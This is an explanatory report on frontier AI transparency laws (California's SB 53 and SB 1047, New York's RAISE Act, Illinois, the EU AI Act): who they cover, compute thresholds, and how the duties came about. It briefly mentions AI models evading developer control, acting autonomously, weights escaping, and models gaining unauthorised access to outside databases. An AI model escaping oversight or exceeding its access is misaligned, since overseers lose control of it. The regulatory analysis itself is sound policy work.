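# Transparency requirements for frontier AI developers and their role in early regulation

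## What are transparency requirements, and which AI developers do they cover?

Transparency requirements for frontier AI developers legally oblige the companies that build the most capable general-purpose AI models to publish how they manage severe risks and to report serious incidents to a public authority. California enacted the first American law of this kind, Senate Bill 53 (SB 53), in September 2025. New York's governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (the RAISE Act) that December and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Illinois followed in July 2026. The European Union imposes overlapping duties through its AI Act, while the United Kingdom has no frontier AI law.

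The American laws concern a narrow class of harms. SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's archive of AI legislation as *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), defines a catastrophic risk as one in which a single incident kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage. The model must also contribute in one of three ways: by giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; by carrying out a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft without meaningful human oversight; or by evading the control of its developer or user. The definition does not cover biased hiring software or deepfakes, though other laws may.

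### Four flows of information

Developers publish two kinds of document. A safety framework (called a "frontier AI framework" in SB 53) describes how a developer assesses and limits catastrophic risks across all its frontier models. A transparency report covers a single model and is published when that model is released. It lists the model's intended uses, any restrictions on use and, for the largest companies, summaries of the risk assessments. Developers may include this material in a system card, the longer technical document that many of them already publish with a new model.

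Companies often use new models internally before releasing them, which can create risks before the public has access. Developers have to publish a transparency report only when they make a model available to others, so SB 53 separately requires large developers to report confidentially on internal use. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule, they must send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from using their own models internally.

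Developers must also report incidents to government. California gives them 15 days from discovering a "critical safety incident", the statutory term for a reportable event, while New York and Illinois give 72 hours. All three states shorten the deadline to 24 hours if someone faces an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The public cannot obtain these reports through records requests and will see only anonymised annual summaries, which begin in California in January 2027.

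SB 53 forbids developers from silencing or punishing employees who work on the risk of critical safety incidents and report a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the Attorney General, a federal authority or a responsible colleague. Large developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel. Illinois has similar protections, but the amended RAISE Act has none. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a comparison of nine frameworks by a Washington think tank, calls this a missed opportunity. The criticism has force because staff disclosures are the only information reaching the public or the state under these laws that does not depend on what the company decides to write down.

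### How disclosure differs from other regulation

A duty to disclose leaves the decision to build or release a model with its developer, whereas a licensing system would require the developer to get an authority's permission first. In 2023 OpenAI argued for licensing powerful models, according to CSIS, but none of the three states adopted the idea. New York and Illinois have a requirement that resembles a licence, because a large developer may not develop, deploy or operate a frontier model there without filing a disclosure statement and paying a share of the agency's costs. But the requirement creates a register. The statement covers the company's names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* nor the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* lets the agency refuse it because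 a model is dangerous.

Mandatory testing would oblige a developer to run particular checks, but SB 53 does not require any specific test. A large developer must describe how it assesses whether a model has dangerous capabilities, summarise the results and state how far outside evaluators took part. It may lawfully report that none did. SB 1047, the Californian bill that Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in 2024, would also have required developers to be able to shut a model down. The Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists this duty among the provisions missing from SB 53, the bill's successor.

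Liability rules determine who pays for harm after it occurs. SB 53 instead penalizes developers for failing to publish or report, making misleading statements, or breaking their own frameworks. The penalties are at most $1 million per violation, and only the Attorney General can sue for them. Developers can still be liable under other laws. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a separate bill, would link disclosure to liability. A developer that published a safety protocol and a transparency report would not be liable for critical harms unless it caused them intentionally or recklessly.

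SB 53 requires more than publication. A large developer must "write, implement, comply with" its framework, so the state can penalise it for breaking its own promises. The company still chooses what to promise, so it can reduce its risk of a penalty by promising less. It may also revise the framework, as long as it publishes any material change with a justification within 30 days.

### The voluntary practice that came first

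Developers were publishing safety frameworks and system cards voluntarily before legislators required them. In May 2024, leading AI companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. CSIS counts 20 signatories, which promised to assess and reduce the risks of their models, protect the models against unauthorised access and publish a framework explaining how. The commitments contain no protection for whistleblowers. CSIS ranks them and a model law proposed by Anthropic as the two lightest of the nine frameworks it compares.

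Publishing safety frameworks became more common. *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published or updated frameworks in 2025, though it adds that most risk management was still voluntary. The frameworks varied in quality. CSIS cites a tracker that grades companies on the Seoul commitments, in which Anthropic received a B– and the other leading developers received a C or worse. Those grades come from a watchdog, not an audit, but California's legislature reached a similar, milder conclusion. In the findings that open SB 53, it called published frameworks an industry best practice but said that not every developer's reporting was consistent or sufficient. New York's legislature adopted that finding almost word for word.

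The statutes adopted a document the industry had designed and attached penalties to it, which explains much of their political appeal. As a result, the companies' own practices shaped what the public now has a right to read.

### Who is covered

In the American states, training compute and revenue determine which developers bear the main duties. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP). A general-purpose model trained with more than 10^26 FLOP is a frontier model, and anyone who trains or starts to train one is a frontier developer. A frontier developer is a "large frontier developer" if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in combined revenue in the previous calendar year.

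Only large developers must produce the safety framework, the risk summaries and the confidential reports on internal use. Smaller frontier developers must still publish a basic transparency report, report critical safety incidents and avoid misleading statements about catastrophic risk. But in all three states, the civil penalties for violating these requirements apply only to large frontier developers, so a smaller company that failed to report an incident would break the law and face no fine under it.

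Accounts of the New York and Illinois tests can mislead because New York changed its test after the RAISE Act was signed. *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026), a memorandum from the law firm Skadden, confirms that the Illinois act as signed on 6 July 2026 uses 10^26 FLOP and $500 million. It also says New York has a further test of $100 million in computing costs. The amended RAISE Act has no such test and matches California on both the FLOP and $500 million figures.

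| Law | Compute test | Revenue test for main duties | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million | In force since January 2026 |
| New York, amended RAISE Act | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million | In force from January 2027 |
| Illinois, SB 315 | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above $500 million | In force from January 2027; framework and audit duties from January 2028 |
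| EU AI Act, top tier | 10^25 FLOP, or designation | None | Enforceable since August 2026 |

The laws do not cover businesses that only use AI. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that under the RAISE Act, a company that only hosts, licenses or builds applications on another developer's model is not a frontier developer. New York also exempts academic research at accredited universities in the state. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* interprets the three laws as covering any developer whose models are accessible to users in those states, even if its head office is elsewhere.

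The EU's upper threshold is ten times lower, at 10^25 FLOP. Providers of models that reach it must evaluate them, assess and reduce risks, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity, so the EU requires substantive safety measures as well as disclosure. The European AI Office, part of the European Commission, can also apply these duties to a model below the threshold by designating it as posing systemic risk. The Commission has been able to enforce these rules since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains.

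### Working out whether a model crosses the line

A rule of thumb gives a model's training compute from its size and the amount of text in its training data:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

Parameters are the numerical values that training adjusts, and a token is a fragment of text, usually shorter than a word. The factor of six arises because, for every token, the model performs roughly two operations per parameter (a multiplication and an addition) to make a prediction, and about four more to work out how each parameter should change.

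Training a model with one trillion parameters on 20 trillion tokens takes 6 × 10^12 × (2 × 10^13) = 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP, so both California and the EU cover the model. A model with 200 billion parameters trained on the same data takes 2.4 × 10^25 FLOP, and only the EU covers it. Its developer would have to train it on about 83 trillion tokens to exceed California's threshold.

The same method works for real models when their developers disclose enough. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the computing behind AI models, used parameter count and dataset size to estimate that training Meta's Llama 3.1-405B took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP. For a model with 405 billion parameters, that figure implies about 15.6 trillion training tokens. The model is above the European threshold and well below the American one.

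The state laws count the compute used for fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other later modifications as well as the original training run, so a model that starts at 9 × 10^25 FLOP can cross the threshold afterwards. Many large models activate only some of their parameters for each token, and for these the formula should count only the active ones. A trillion-parameter model that used 50 billion parameters per token, trained on the same 20 trillion tokens, would need about 6 × 10^24 FLOP, which is below both thresholds.

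### How many models the thresholds catch

Nobody outside the companies knows for certain how many models exceed the compute thresholds. The latest published count, which CSIS took from Epoch AI's data in May 2026, lists three models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP (xAI's Grok 3 and Grok 4, and OpenAI's GPT-4.5) and around fifteen between 10^25 and 10^26. But Epoch AI's list from mid-2025 had 33 models above 10^25, many with rough or speculative figures. On that list, GPT-4.5 was at 6.4 × 10^25, below the American threshold of 10^26, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 was above it, at a speculative 1.5 × 10^26.

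Such disagreements are to be expected given the methods. When a developer discloses too little, Epoch AI often infers compute from a model's scores on standard tests, and in its own checks those estimates missed the true figure by a factor of 2.2 on average. Even the records it labels "confident" have a margin of error of a factor of three in either direction. The estimates are accurate enough to chart a trend, but not to determine whether the law covers a model near the compute threshold.

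CSIS concludes from its count that SB 53 would in practice cover only xAI and OpenAI, which is very probably too narrow. The three models CSIS counted don't include Anthropic's Mythos, released to a restricted group in April 2026, although by CSIS's own account Mythos's skill at finding software vulnerabilities led the White House to consider reviewing such models before release. Epoch AI finds that the compute used to train frontier language models has grown about fivefold a year since 2020, yet its largest known training run is still Grok 4, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP. It is more likely that some runs above the threshold are undisclosed than that frontier compute has stopped growing.

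The number of models above the compute thresholds should rise steeply. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected about 30 notable models above 10^26 FLOP by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from 10 to 80, and more than 200 by 2030. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, a forecast from the Centre for the Governance of AI, projects that 103 to 306 models will exceed the European threshold by the end of 2028.

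A developer knows how much compute it uses, so transparency duties can apply even without a public record of that compute. But outsiders have trouble checking whether a company that discloses nothing is breaking the law or isn't covered by it. New York and Illinois must each publish a list of the large developers that have filed disclosure statements, which will help a little.

### What the thresholds miss, and how they can change

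Legislators chose compute because it tracks capability reasonably well and because a developer can usually tell before training whether it will cross the threshold. But the relationship between compute and capability is loose. Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?* reports that Grok 4's initial training used more data than any earlier model's, yet evaluators did not find it markedly better than smaller models such as GPT-5. Bengio and colleagues report that improvements increasingly come from techniques applied after initial training. Reinforcement learning, one of these techniques, counts towards the American threshold, but letting a model use more computing power while it answers adds nothing to training compute.

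Compute thresholds can miss small, efficient models. Epoch AI judges that OpenAI's compact reasoning models, including o3-mini and o4-mini, probably fall below even 10^25 FLOP. The American tests apply to models as well as companies, so a large developer doesn't need a transparency report for a model below the compute threshold, however capable it is.

Distillation widens the gap in coverage because a developer can use a large model to train a smaller one that keeps much of the original's ability, and the smaller model's own training may be cheap. The National Law Review quotes an earlier version of the RAISE Act that explicitly covered distilled models if their computing costs reached $5 million. The final text dropped the provision. CSIS defends the change, arguing that a rule naming one technique will miss the next one. That is a fair objection to the drafting, but dropping the provision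 leaves capable distilled models uncovered.

The revenue test also leaves a gap because it does not count investment. A developer with billions of dollars from investors but no product yet could train a model above 10^26 FLOP and avoid the main duties. The California legislature knowingly accepted a similar risk, acknowledging in its findings that smaller companies, or models behind the frontier, may one day pose significant catastrophic risk and require further legislation.

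All the American laws provide for reviews of their definitions of who is covered, but none lets an agency change those definitions. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must recommend each year whether to update them, considering whether outsiders can verify who is covered. The legislature then decides. Earlier drafts of SB 53 would have let the Attorney General change the definitions by regulation, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. New York's new office can add reporting requirements by rule, but it can only recommend updates to the statute itself, beginning in 2028. Illinois's agency can also recommend updates, beginning in 2029.

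The EU can act faster through designation. The European Commission has indicated that a model's autonomy and tool use can be decisive, so the AI Office could cover a small but capable model behind an AI agent without new legislation. But designation depends on an official's decision, which is harder for a developer to predict than its training compute, which it can calculate in advance.

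## When and why were transparency duties added to SB 1047?

Senator Scott Wiener of San Francisco introduced SB 1047 on 7 February 2024, and both houses passed it at the end of August. Every version of the bill required developers to report to the state, and gave them 72 hours to report a safety incident. Legislators added the duty to publish safety documents in August, less than two weeks before the final vote. The common account that they added transparency later is therefore true only of the duty to publish.

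### Reports to the state came first

The first version, the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024), applied to models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP or with similar performance. Before training such a model, a developer had to determine whether it could reasonably rule out hazardous capabilities, which the bill called making a "positive safety determination". These capabilities included helping someone make a weapon that causes mass casualties and enabling cyberattacks that do at least $500 million of damage to critical infrastructure. A developer that could not rule them out had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down, and write a "safety and security protocol", the bill's name for a safety framework.

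Most of the resulting information would have gone to a new regulator, the Frontier Model Division, inside California's Department of Technology. Developers would have had to send the Division their protocols and report every "artificial intelligence safety incident" to it within 72 hours. Each year, the chief technology officer or someone more senior would have had to certify that the company was complying, describe the model's hazardous capabilities and assess the risk that the protocol would be insufficient.

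The original bill also protected whistleblowers. Developers could not stop employees from taking evidence of violations to the Attorney General, or punish them for it. *California's SB-1047* (2024), a summary by the law firm DLA Piper from 20 February, lists both this protection and the 72-hour rule among the bill's main requirements. Wiener later told a committee that the protections had been in the bill "since the very beginning", according to a CalMatters transcript of the hearing.

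The public would have learned much less than the state. The Division had to publish anonymised incident reports and a summary of its findings from the annual certifications, and the Attorney General could release whistleblowers' complaints. Developers themselves had to publish only a price list for access to their models. The first version also mentioned outside audits, but it required developers to use third parties only "as appropriate".

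The legislative record explains the bill's safety duties better than its reporting duties. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis for a hearing on 2 April, includes Wiener's case for the compute threshold. He argued that the largest existing models, at about 10^25 FLOP, were showing warning signs, so developers should test anything ten times larger before releasing it. The analysis also includes a think tank's warning that a government that waits for concrete harm will almost certainly act too late. These arguments support testing and precaution, but they don't explain why developers had to report incidents to the Division within three days. The most likely reason is that the Division needed information from the companies to write guidance and advise the Attorney General on violations.

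By 16 April the bill, now called the *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (California Legislature, 2024), had two further provisions that strengthened the flow of information. It required executives to make the annual certification under penalty of perjury. It also gave employees an anonymous channel for complaints inside the company, with monthly updates on what the developer had done about each one.

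### June: a staff letter and compulsory audits

In June 2024 a group of current and former AI company staff published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They wrote that companies had strong financial incentives to avoid effective oversight, and that internal governance would not be enough to change this. *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), an analysis by the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection for a hearing on 18 June, opens with the letter. The committee highlighted the staff's complaint that companies had only "weak obligations" to tell the world what they knew about AI's risks, and wrote that the bill sought to strengthen those obligations.

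This is the clearest link in the committee analyses between SB 1047 and a demand for disclosure, but the letter could not have prompted the reporting duties, which Wiener had introduced four months before it appeared. The committee's own amendments also did not require public disclosure, since the protocol would still go only to the Division.

The committee did make outside audits compulsory. From January 2028, a developer would need a certificate of compliance from an auditor accredited by the Division before it could use or release a covered model. The analysis gives no separate reason for this change. A reasonable inference from the letter is that someone outside a company should check it if its internal governance cannot be trusted.

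Another amendment made it harder to avoid the reporting duties. In April legislators had turned the positive safety determination into an optional "limited duty exemption", which let a developer certify that its planned model was safe and avoid most of the bill's requirements. The California Chamber of Commerce, which led a coalition of trade associations against SB 1047, called this a catch-22 because developers had to judge a model before it existed. The committee agreed that the exemption was confusing and abolished it, but not in the way the Chamber wanted. Every developer of a covered model would now have to write a protocol and assess the model's risks.

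### August: publication replaces filing

The proposal to publish protocols came from Anthropic, a company the bill would regulate. In a letter of 23 July to the Assembly Appropriations Committee, Anthropic (2024) said it did not support SB 1047 as it stood but would if legislators made a long list of changes. One was to have developers publish a redacted protocol "in place of filing" it with the Division, which Anthropic wanted to abolish.

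Under Anthropic's plan, the state would require each developer to have and publish a protocol but would not decide what went into it. Before any harm occurred, the state could act mainly against companies that failed to publish or follow a protocol, or that lied about it. But if a weak protocol contributed to a catastrophe, the developer would share liability.

Anthropic argued that AI safety was too young a field for fixed rules, noting that it had found many ambiguities in its own safety framework when it first applied it to a product launch. It said a state agency with a broad mandate and no experience of building frontier models might require the wrong things. Published protocols, in its view, would let best practice develop and record what each company believed reasonable care to be. Anthropic also said the public deserved honesty about how the protocols worked. These are serious arguments,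 but Anthropic had an interest in the outcome, since its proposal would free it from a regulator with power over its methods.

The publication requirement was probably added on 19 August. Anthropic's request shows that the bill did not yet require publication in late July, and LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024), an index of the drafts, lists only two later amendments, on 19 and 22 August. On 21 August, before the second of these, Anthropic (2024) wrote to Governor Newsom and praised the amended bill for making companies be honest with the public about their protocols.

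Wiener confirmed that Anthropic had influenced the August amendments. *California weakens bill to prevent AI disasters before final vote* (Zeff, 2024) quotes a statement in which he said he had accepted "a number of very reasonable amendments" and believed they addressed the core concerns of Anthropic and many others in the industry. He did not explain why the publication duty was added. Anthropic's letter as the cause is therefore an inference, but a strong one, because the company asked for a specific change and the bill contained it within a month. The committees also quoted objections from other companies' trade associations, but these were about the compute threshold, the exemption, shutdown and liability, and none asked for publication.

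The final text, which the California Legislature sent to Newsom in September, required each developer to "conspicuously publish" a redacted copy of its protocol and send the same copy to the Attorney General, who could ask for the full version. Developers could redact only what was reasonably necessary to protect public safety, trade secrets or legally confidential information. A developer that materially changed its protocol had 30 days to publish the new version.

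The final bill also required developers to publish redacted audit reports, which Anthropic's July letter had not requested. The record contains no explanation for this addition, but legislators may simply have extended the new rule for protocols to audits. Developers would have to hire an independent auditor every year from January 2026, two years earlier than under the June version. The June version had also barred them from releasing a model without an auditor's certificate. The final text removed that condition, and Anthropic noted that developers could ignore the auditor's recommendations.

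| Duty | First version, February 2024 | Main change | Final text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | To the Division within 72 hours | June: only if the incident increases the risk of critical harm | To the Attorney General within 72 hours |
| Compliance statement | Annual, to the Division | By April: under penalty of perjury | Annual, to the Attorney General, without the perjury clause |
| Safety protocol | Filed with the Division | August: publication | Redacted copy published |
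| Third-party audit | "As appropriate" | June: compulsory from 2028, before release | Annual from 2026, not a condition of release |
| Audit report | None | After June: publication | Redacted copy published |
| Whistleblower protection | For reports to the Attorney General | By April: anonymous internal channel | Extended to contractors' staff and to dangers that break no law |

Legislators did not adopt some of Anthropic's proposals. Anthropic wanted developers to have 15 days to report incidents, because a 72-hour deadline could distract people dealing with the incident. Legislators kept the 72-hour deadline, although California chose 15 days a year later in SB 53. Anthropic also wanted to limit whistleblower protection to reports of false statements and breaches of the protocol, and to exclude contractors. The final text protected employees who reported an unreasonable risk of critical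 harm, even if their employer had broken no law.

### What the bill lost as disclosure grew

The bill's largest loss was the Frontier Model Division. In June the Assembly committee had expanded the Division's powers to include accrediting auditors and updating the compute threshold, and had placed it under a five-member Board of Frontier Models. In August legislators removed the Division from the bill but kept the board, enlarging it to nine members. The Government Operations Agency, an existing state agency, would update the threshold and write binding rules for auditors, but its guidance on protocols would not bind developers. The Attorney General would receive incident reports and compliance statements.

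The first version of the bill required the Division to publish anonymised incident reports and summaries of the annual certifications. Neither task appears in the official summary of the final bill, so both were probably dropped along with the Division. If so, the public would have gained access to the developers' own documents but not to a regulator's account of what had gone wrong across the industry.

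The published protocol would also have contained less than the one the February bill required developers to file. The earlier protocol had to name the specific tests and results that would rule out a hazardous capability, in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. The final text required a description of the testing procedure. Developers still had to record their tests in repeatable detail, but they would keep those records themselves. Anthropic had asked for lower expectations about this detail, pointing out that a training run can last months and that a company cannot specify every later test before the run begins.

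Legislators weakened the penalties too. Under the first version, the Attorney General could seek up to 10 percent of a model's development cost, excluding labour, for a first violation of any kind, and up to 30 percent for later ones. The final text based these fines on computing costs alone and limited them to violations that caused death, injury, property damage or theft, or that posed an imminent threat to public safety. A developer that spent $100 million on computing for a training run could face a fine of up to $10 million if a first violation caused such harm. If it failed to publish its protocol but caused no such harm or threat, the Attorney General could ask a court to order publication but could not seek this fine.

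The underlying safety duty became looser as well. In June, the bill still required developers to give "reasonable assurance" that their models posed no unreasonable risk of critical harm, while the final version required them to take reasonable care. SB 1047 still went beyond disclosure, requiring developers to be able to shut a model down and barring them from releasing one that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. In deciding whether a developer had taken reasonable care, a court could consider the quality of its protocol, as Anthropic had also requested.

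Anthropic did not think disclosure was enough. It told Newsom that with transparency alone, companies could declare very weak safety practices and face nothing worse than public disapproval, so the law needed stronger incentives such as liability. It judged that the amended bill's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but was not certain. It remained uneasy about the audits, the Attorney General's power to seek injunctions before any harm had occurred, and the absence of changes it had requested.

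### An incident did not require harm

The final text defined an artificial intelligence safety incident as one that "demonstrably increases the risk of a critical harm occurring" in any of four ways:

- a model acts autonomously, other than at a user's request;
- someone steals, leaks, misuses or gains unauthorised access to the model's weights (its trained parameters), or the weights escape;
- technical or administrative controls suffer a critical failure;
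- someone uses a model without authorisation to cause critical harm or materially enable it.

"Critical harm" meant mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. It also meant mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage from a cyberattack on critical infrastructure, or from a model that acted with limited human oversight and did something that would be a crime if a person did it. Other harms of comparable severity also counted.

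The definition therefore covered near misses. If a thief copied the weights of a model that could help make a biological weapon, the developer would have to report the theft within 72 hours, even if no one had used the copy. The 72 hours began when the developer learned of the incident or knew enough to reasonably believe that one had happened.

SB 1047 never required harm to have occurred for an event to count as an incident, but amendments gradually added a requirement of increased risk. In the February version, any theft of a covered model's weights or critical failure of the controls on a hazardous capability counted, regardless of how much it raised the risk of a catastrophe. The April amendments added a test of increased risk for autonomous behaviour, and in June the Assembly committee applied a similar test to all four categories of incident. The committee said it wanted to simplify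 the bill by framing everything in terms of critical harm.

The word "demonstrably" let developers argue that an ambiguous event fell outside the definition, and they would make the first judgement themselves, under time pressure and with a reason not to report. But the February wording might have produced more reports of minor failures than the Division could handle. The final wording was also broader in one respect for autonomous behaviour. The first version had covered only a "sustained sequence of unsafe behavior", but now a single unrequested action could count if it raised the risk.

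### The veto

The narrower bill won less support in the Senate than an earlier version, although Anthropic had predicted it would win more. Senators passed the earlier version by 32 votes to 1 and the final one by 29 to 9, according to *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Heads to the Governor*, from Senator Scott Wiener's office. Three advocacy groups sponsored the bill: the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. The technology trade groups TechNet and Chamber of Progress had opposed it, as had the Chamber of Commerce. Anthropic attributed much of the opposition to the bill's supporters, who in its view had paid too little attention to unnecessary burdens until very late.

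Newsom vetoed SB 1047 on 29 September 2024. In his veto message, he objected that the bill focused on the largest and most expensive models. He argued that smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so the bill could give the public a false sense of security. He also objected that it applied strict standards even to basic functions, without considering whether a system was used in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules based on evidence about how AI systems and their capabilities were developing, but he agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting and that developers should adopt safety protocols.

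When Newsom vetoed SB 1047, he raised no objection to published protocols, incident reports or whistleblower protection. This does not prove that he approved of them, and his complaint about model size applied to them too, since the whole bill relied on one definition of a covered model. Yet SB 53, which he signed a year later, used the same threshold of 10^26 FLOP. That suggests he objected less to using size to decide who must disclose than to using it to decide who must meet a safety standard.

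## Why did later laws make transparency their core?

After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom asked a group of experts how California should govern frontier AI. They argued that governments lacked evidence about the technology's risks and should require developers to provide it, which gave legislators a reason to want transparency. Legislators got little beyond transparency, in large part because of industry opposition.

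### The evidence argument

Three academics led the group: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, a think tank. They published a draft in March 2025, received more than 60 responses and issued the final text on 17 June. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer et al., 2025) endorsed no particular bill, but SB 53's supporters presented the bill as a way to carry out the report's recommendations.

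The argument starts from what scientists advising governments have called an "evidence dilemma". A government that acts early may impose rules that prove useless, while one that waits may act too late if AI capabilities suddenly jump. There is already clear evidence that people use AI for scams and that models can be biased. The evidence on AI-enabled hacking, biological attacks and loss of control is growing but inconclusive. Experts disagree about whether these dangers are decades away or could arrive within months.

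Developers hold much of the missing evidence because they test models before release, use them internally and know which safeguards they have applied. Bommasani and colleagues cite an index that scored 14 major developers on how much they disclosed in 2024. The average score was 47 percent for risks, 31 percent for safeguards and 15 percent for a model's effects once people were using it.

A duty to disclose therefore looks like a safer first step than a technical standard. Companies already produce much of this information for their own use, so the burden is modest if the risks prove small. If they prove large, legislators find out sooner and know more about what to regulate. A disclosure duty also avoids writing today's testing methods into law while they are still immature.

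The argument has limits, some of which the group acknowledged. Developers can disclose only what they know, and they don't fully understand their own models. The group therefore called its approach "trust but verify" and also recommended outside evaluation, incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. A harder problem is that the argument doesn't establish how much evidence should lead to stricter rules, so a reluctant legislature could always ask for more.

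*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, Singer, Cuéllar and others, 2026) restated the case for transparency a year after SB 53 passed. By then, models had found and exploited previously unknown software vulnerabilities and gained unauthorised access to outside databases. These events make the risks less hypothetical, but they don't show that disclosure laws are the best way to learn about such risks. Several of the writers also worked on the original report, and Cuéllar has since joined Anthropic.

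### Do the historical cases support it?

Bommasani and colleagues rely on three main historical cases: tobacco, energy and the internet. These cases support early action and outside checks more strongly than they support disclosure alone.

Tobacco companies' own research confirmed that smoking was harmful, but in public they stressed uncertainty and funded organisations that would call for more studies. This is good evidence that companies may hide damaging findings. But outsiders had already found the danger. The American Cancer Society reported in 1954 that the death rate was 52 percent higher among smokers, yet the first federal rule came only in 1966. That rule was itself a disclosure rule, requiring each packet to warn that smoking "may be hazardous to your health". More disclosure would have made denial harder, but missing information was not the main obstacle to regulation.

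The energy case is similar. In 1968, researchers commissioned by the American Petroleum Institute warned that rising carbon dioxide could melt ice caps and raise sea levels. ExxonMobil's scientists later modelled global warming with 63 to 83 percent accuracy, while the company publicly called such projections speculative. Bommasani and colleagues suggest that independent assessment could have led to better policy. That is uncertain, because academics were already reaching the same conclusions as the industry's own researchers.

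The argument fits AI better than tobacco or oil in one respect, because outsiders cannot test a model that its developer keeps private. Epidemiologists could study smokers, and climate scientists could measure the atmosphere, without a company's permission. The public would therefore learn more from disclosure about AI than it would have from disclosure about cigarettes.

The internet case shows that early design choices are hard to reverse. Engineers designed the early network for a small group of trusted users, and researchers were warning about weak computer security by the 1970s. In 1988 a graduate student's experimental program, the Morris worm, spread out of control and compromised 5 to 10 percent of connected machines within a day. Many of the weaknesses remained as the network became commercial. But the warnings were public, so the case supports early security standards at least as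 well as it supports disclosure. It is also an argument against waiting to gather evidence if developers are making irreversible choices in the meantime.

In the group's three short success stories, on pesticide regulation, building codes and seat belts, governments imposed substantive rules. California's building code, for example, limits the height of a stair to 7.5 inches. These examples show that industries can prosper under detailed regulation once regulators know what to require. They suggest that disclosure is preparation for later rules rather than a substitute for them.

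Bommasani and colleagues discuss aviation only briefly, as a model for incident reporting. NASA collects confidential safety reports on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration, the industry's regulator, and some aviation schemes offer limited immunity to people who report. These protections address a weakness that Bommasani and colleagues note in incident reporting, which is that compliance can be low even where reporting is compulsory, as with reactions to vaccines. But they give no figures for accidents that aviation reporting prevented. The model may also transfer poorly to AI, because there are so few frontier developers that it is hard to disguise which company a report concerns.

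Some commenters on the draft objected that AI companies already publish far more about safety than tobacco or oil companies did. The group replied that it was not attributing the same motives to AI companies. The objection weakens the comparison but not the case for a legal duty to publish, since a company can stop voluntary publication at any time.

### SB 53: from whistleblowers to transparency

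Senator Wiener's next bill, SB 53, mainly protected whistleblowers at AI companies when he introduced it in February 2025, according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* (2025), a newsletter from a firm that tracks state legislation. The bill still contained no duty to publish safety documents when the Senate passed it 37 to 0 in May.

Wiener added the transparency duties to the bill on 8 July. Developers would have to publish safety protocols and a report on each new model, and tell the Attorney General about critical incidents within 15 days. SB 1047's publication requirement had also been added by amendment, but this amendment also added incident reporting. Wiener said the new bill also differed from SB 1047 in having "no liability."

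Two recent events made this a good time to expand the bill. The expert group had published its final report three weeks earlier, which MultiState thought may have given Wiener the go-ahead. At the start of July, the US Senate had voted 99–1 to remove a moratorium on state AI laws from a federal budget bill. If the moratorium had passed, California might have been unable to enforce the new duties.

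Anthropic published its own proposal for a transparency law on 7 July, the day before Wiener's amendments. It offered this as a template for state, federal or international legislation that would apply only to the largest developers. CSIS compared nine frameworks and was surprised that only Anthropic's lacked security measures such as protection for model weights. The proposal appeared too late to explain Wiener's decision to add transparency, but it influenced the details. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis for a hearing on 16 July, cites Anthropic's proposal when recommending that the bill cover only companies with more than $100 million in annual revenue.

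The committee strengthened the bill in other ways, including by adding outside audits from 2030. In September, legislators reversed much of this. They narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns", according to a second analysis, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), for a hearing on 11 September.

| Provision | Before the September amendments | After them |
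|---|---|---|
| Revenue test for the main duties | $100 million | $500 million |
| Outside audits | Annual, from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | $10 million | $1 million |
| Risk assessments of internal use | Published | Confidential summaries sent to the state |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable if it causes death or injury |
| Changes to who is covered | By the Attorney General | By the legislature, on a department's advice |
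| Whistleblower protection | Included contractors | Excludes contractors |

Encode Justice, Secure AI Project and Economic Security California Action sponsored the bill. Its supporters included labour unions, child-safety groups, AI safety organisations and the University of California. The committee listed one frontier developer, Anthropic, among the supporters and none among the opponents. Trade associations led the opposition. Chamber of Progress and the Silicon Valley Leadership Group opposed the bill outright, while the California Chamber of Commerce, TechNet and the Computer & Communications Industry Association opposed it unless legislators amended it further. The committee cautioned that some groups may not have had time to respond to the latest changes.

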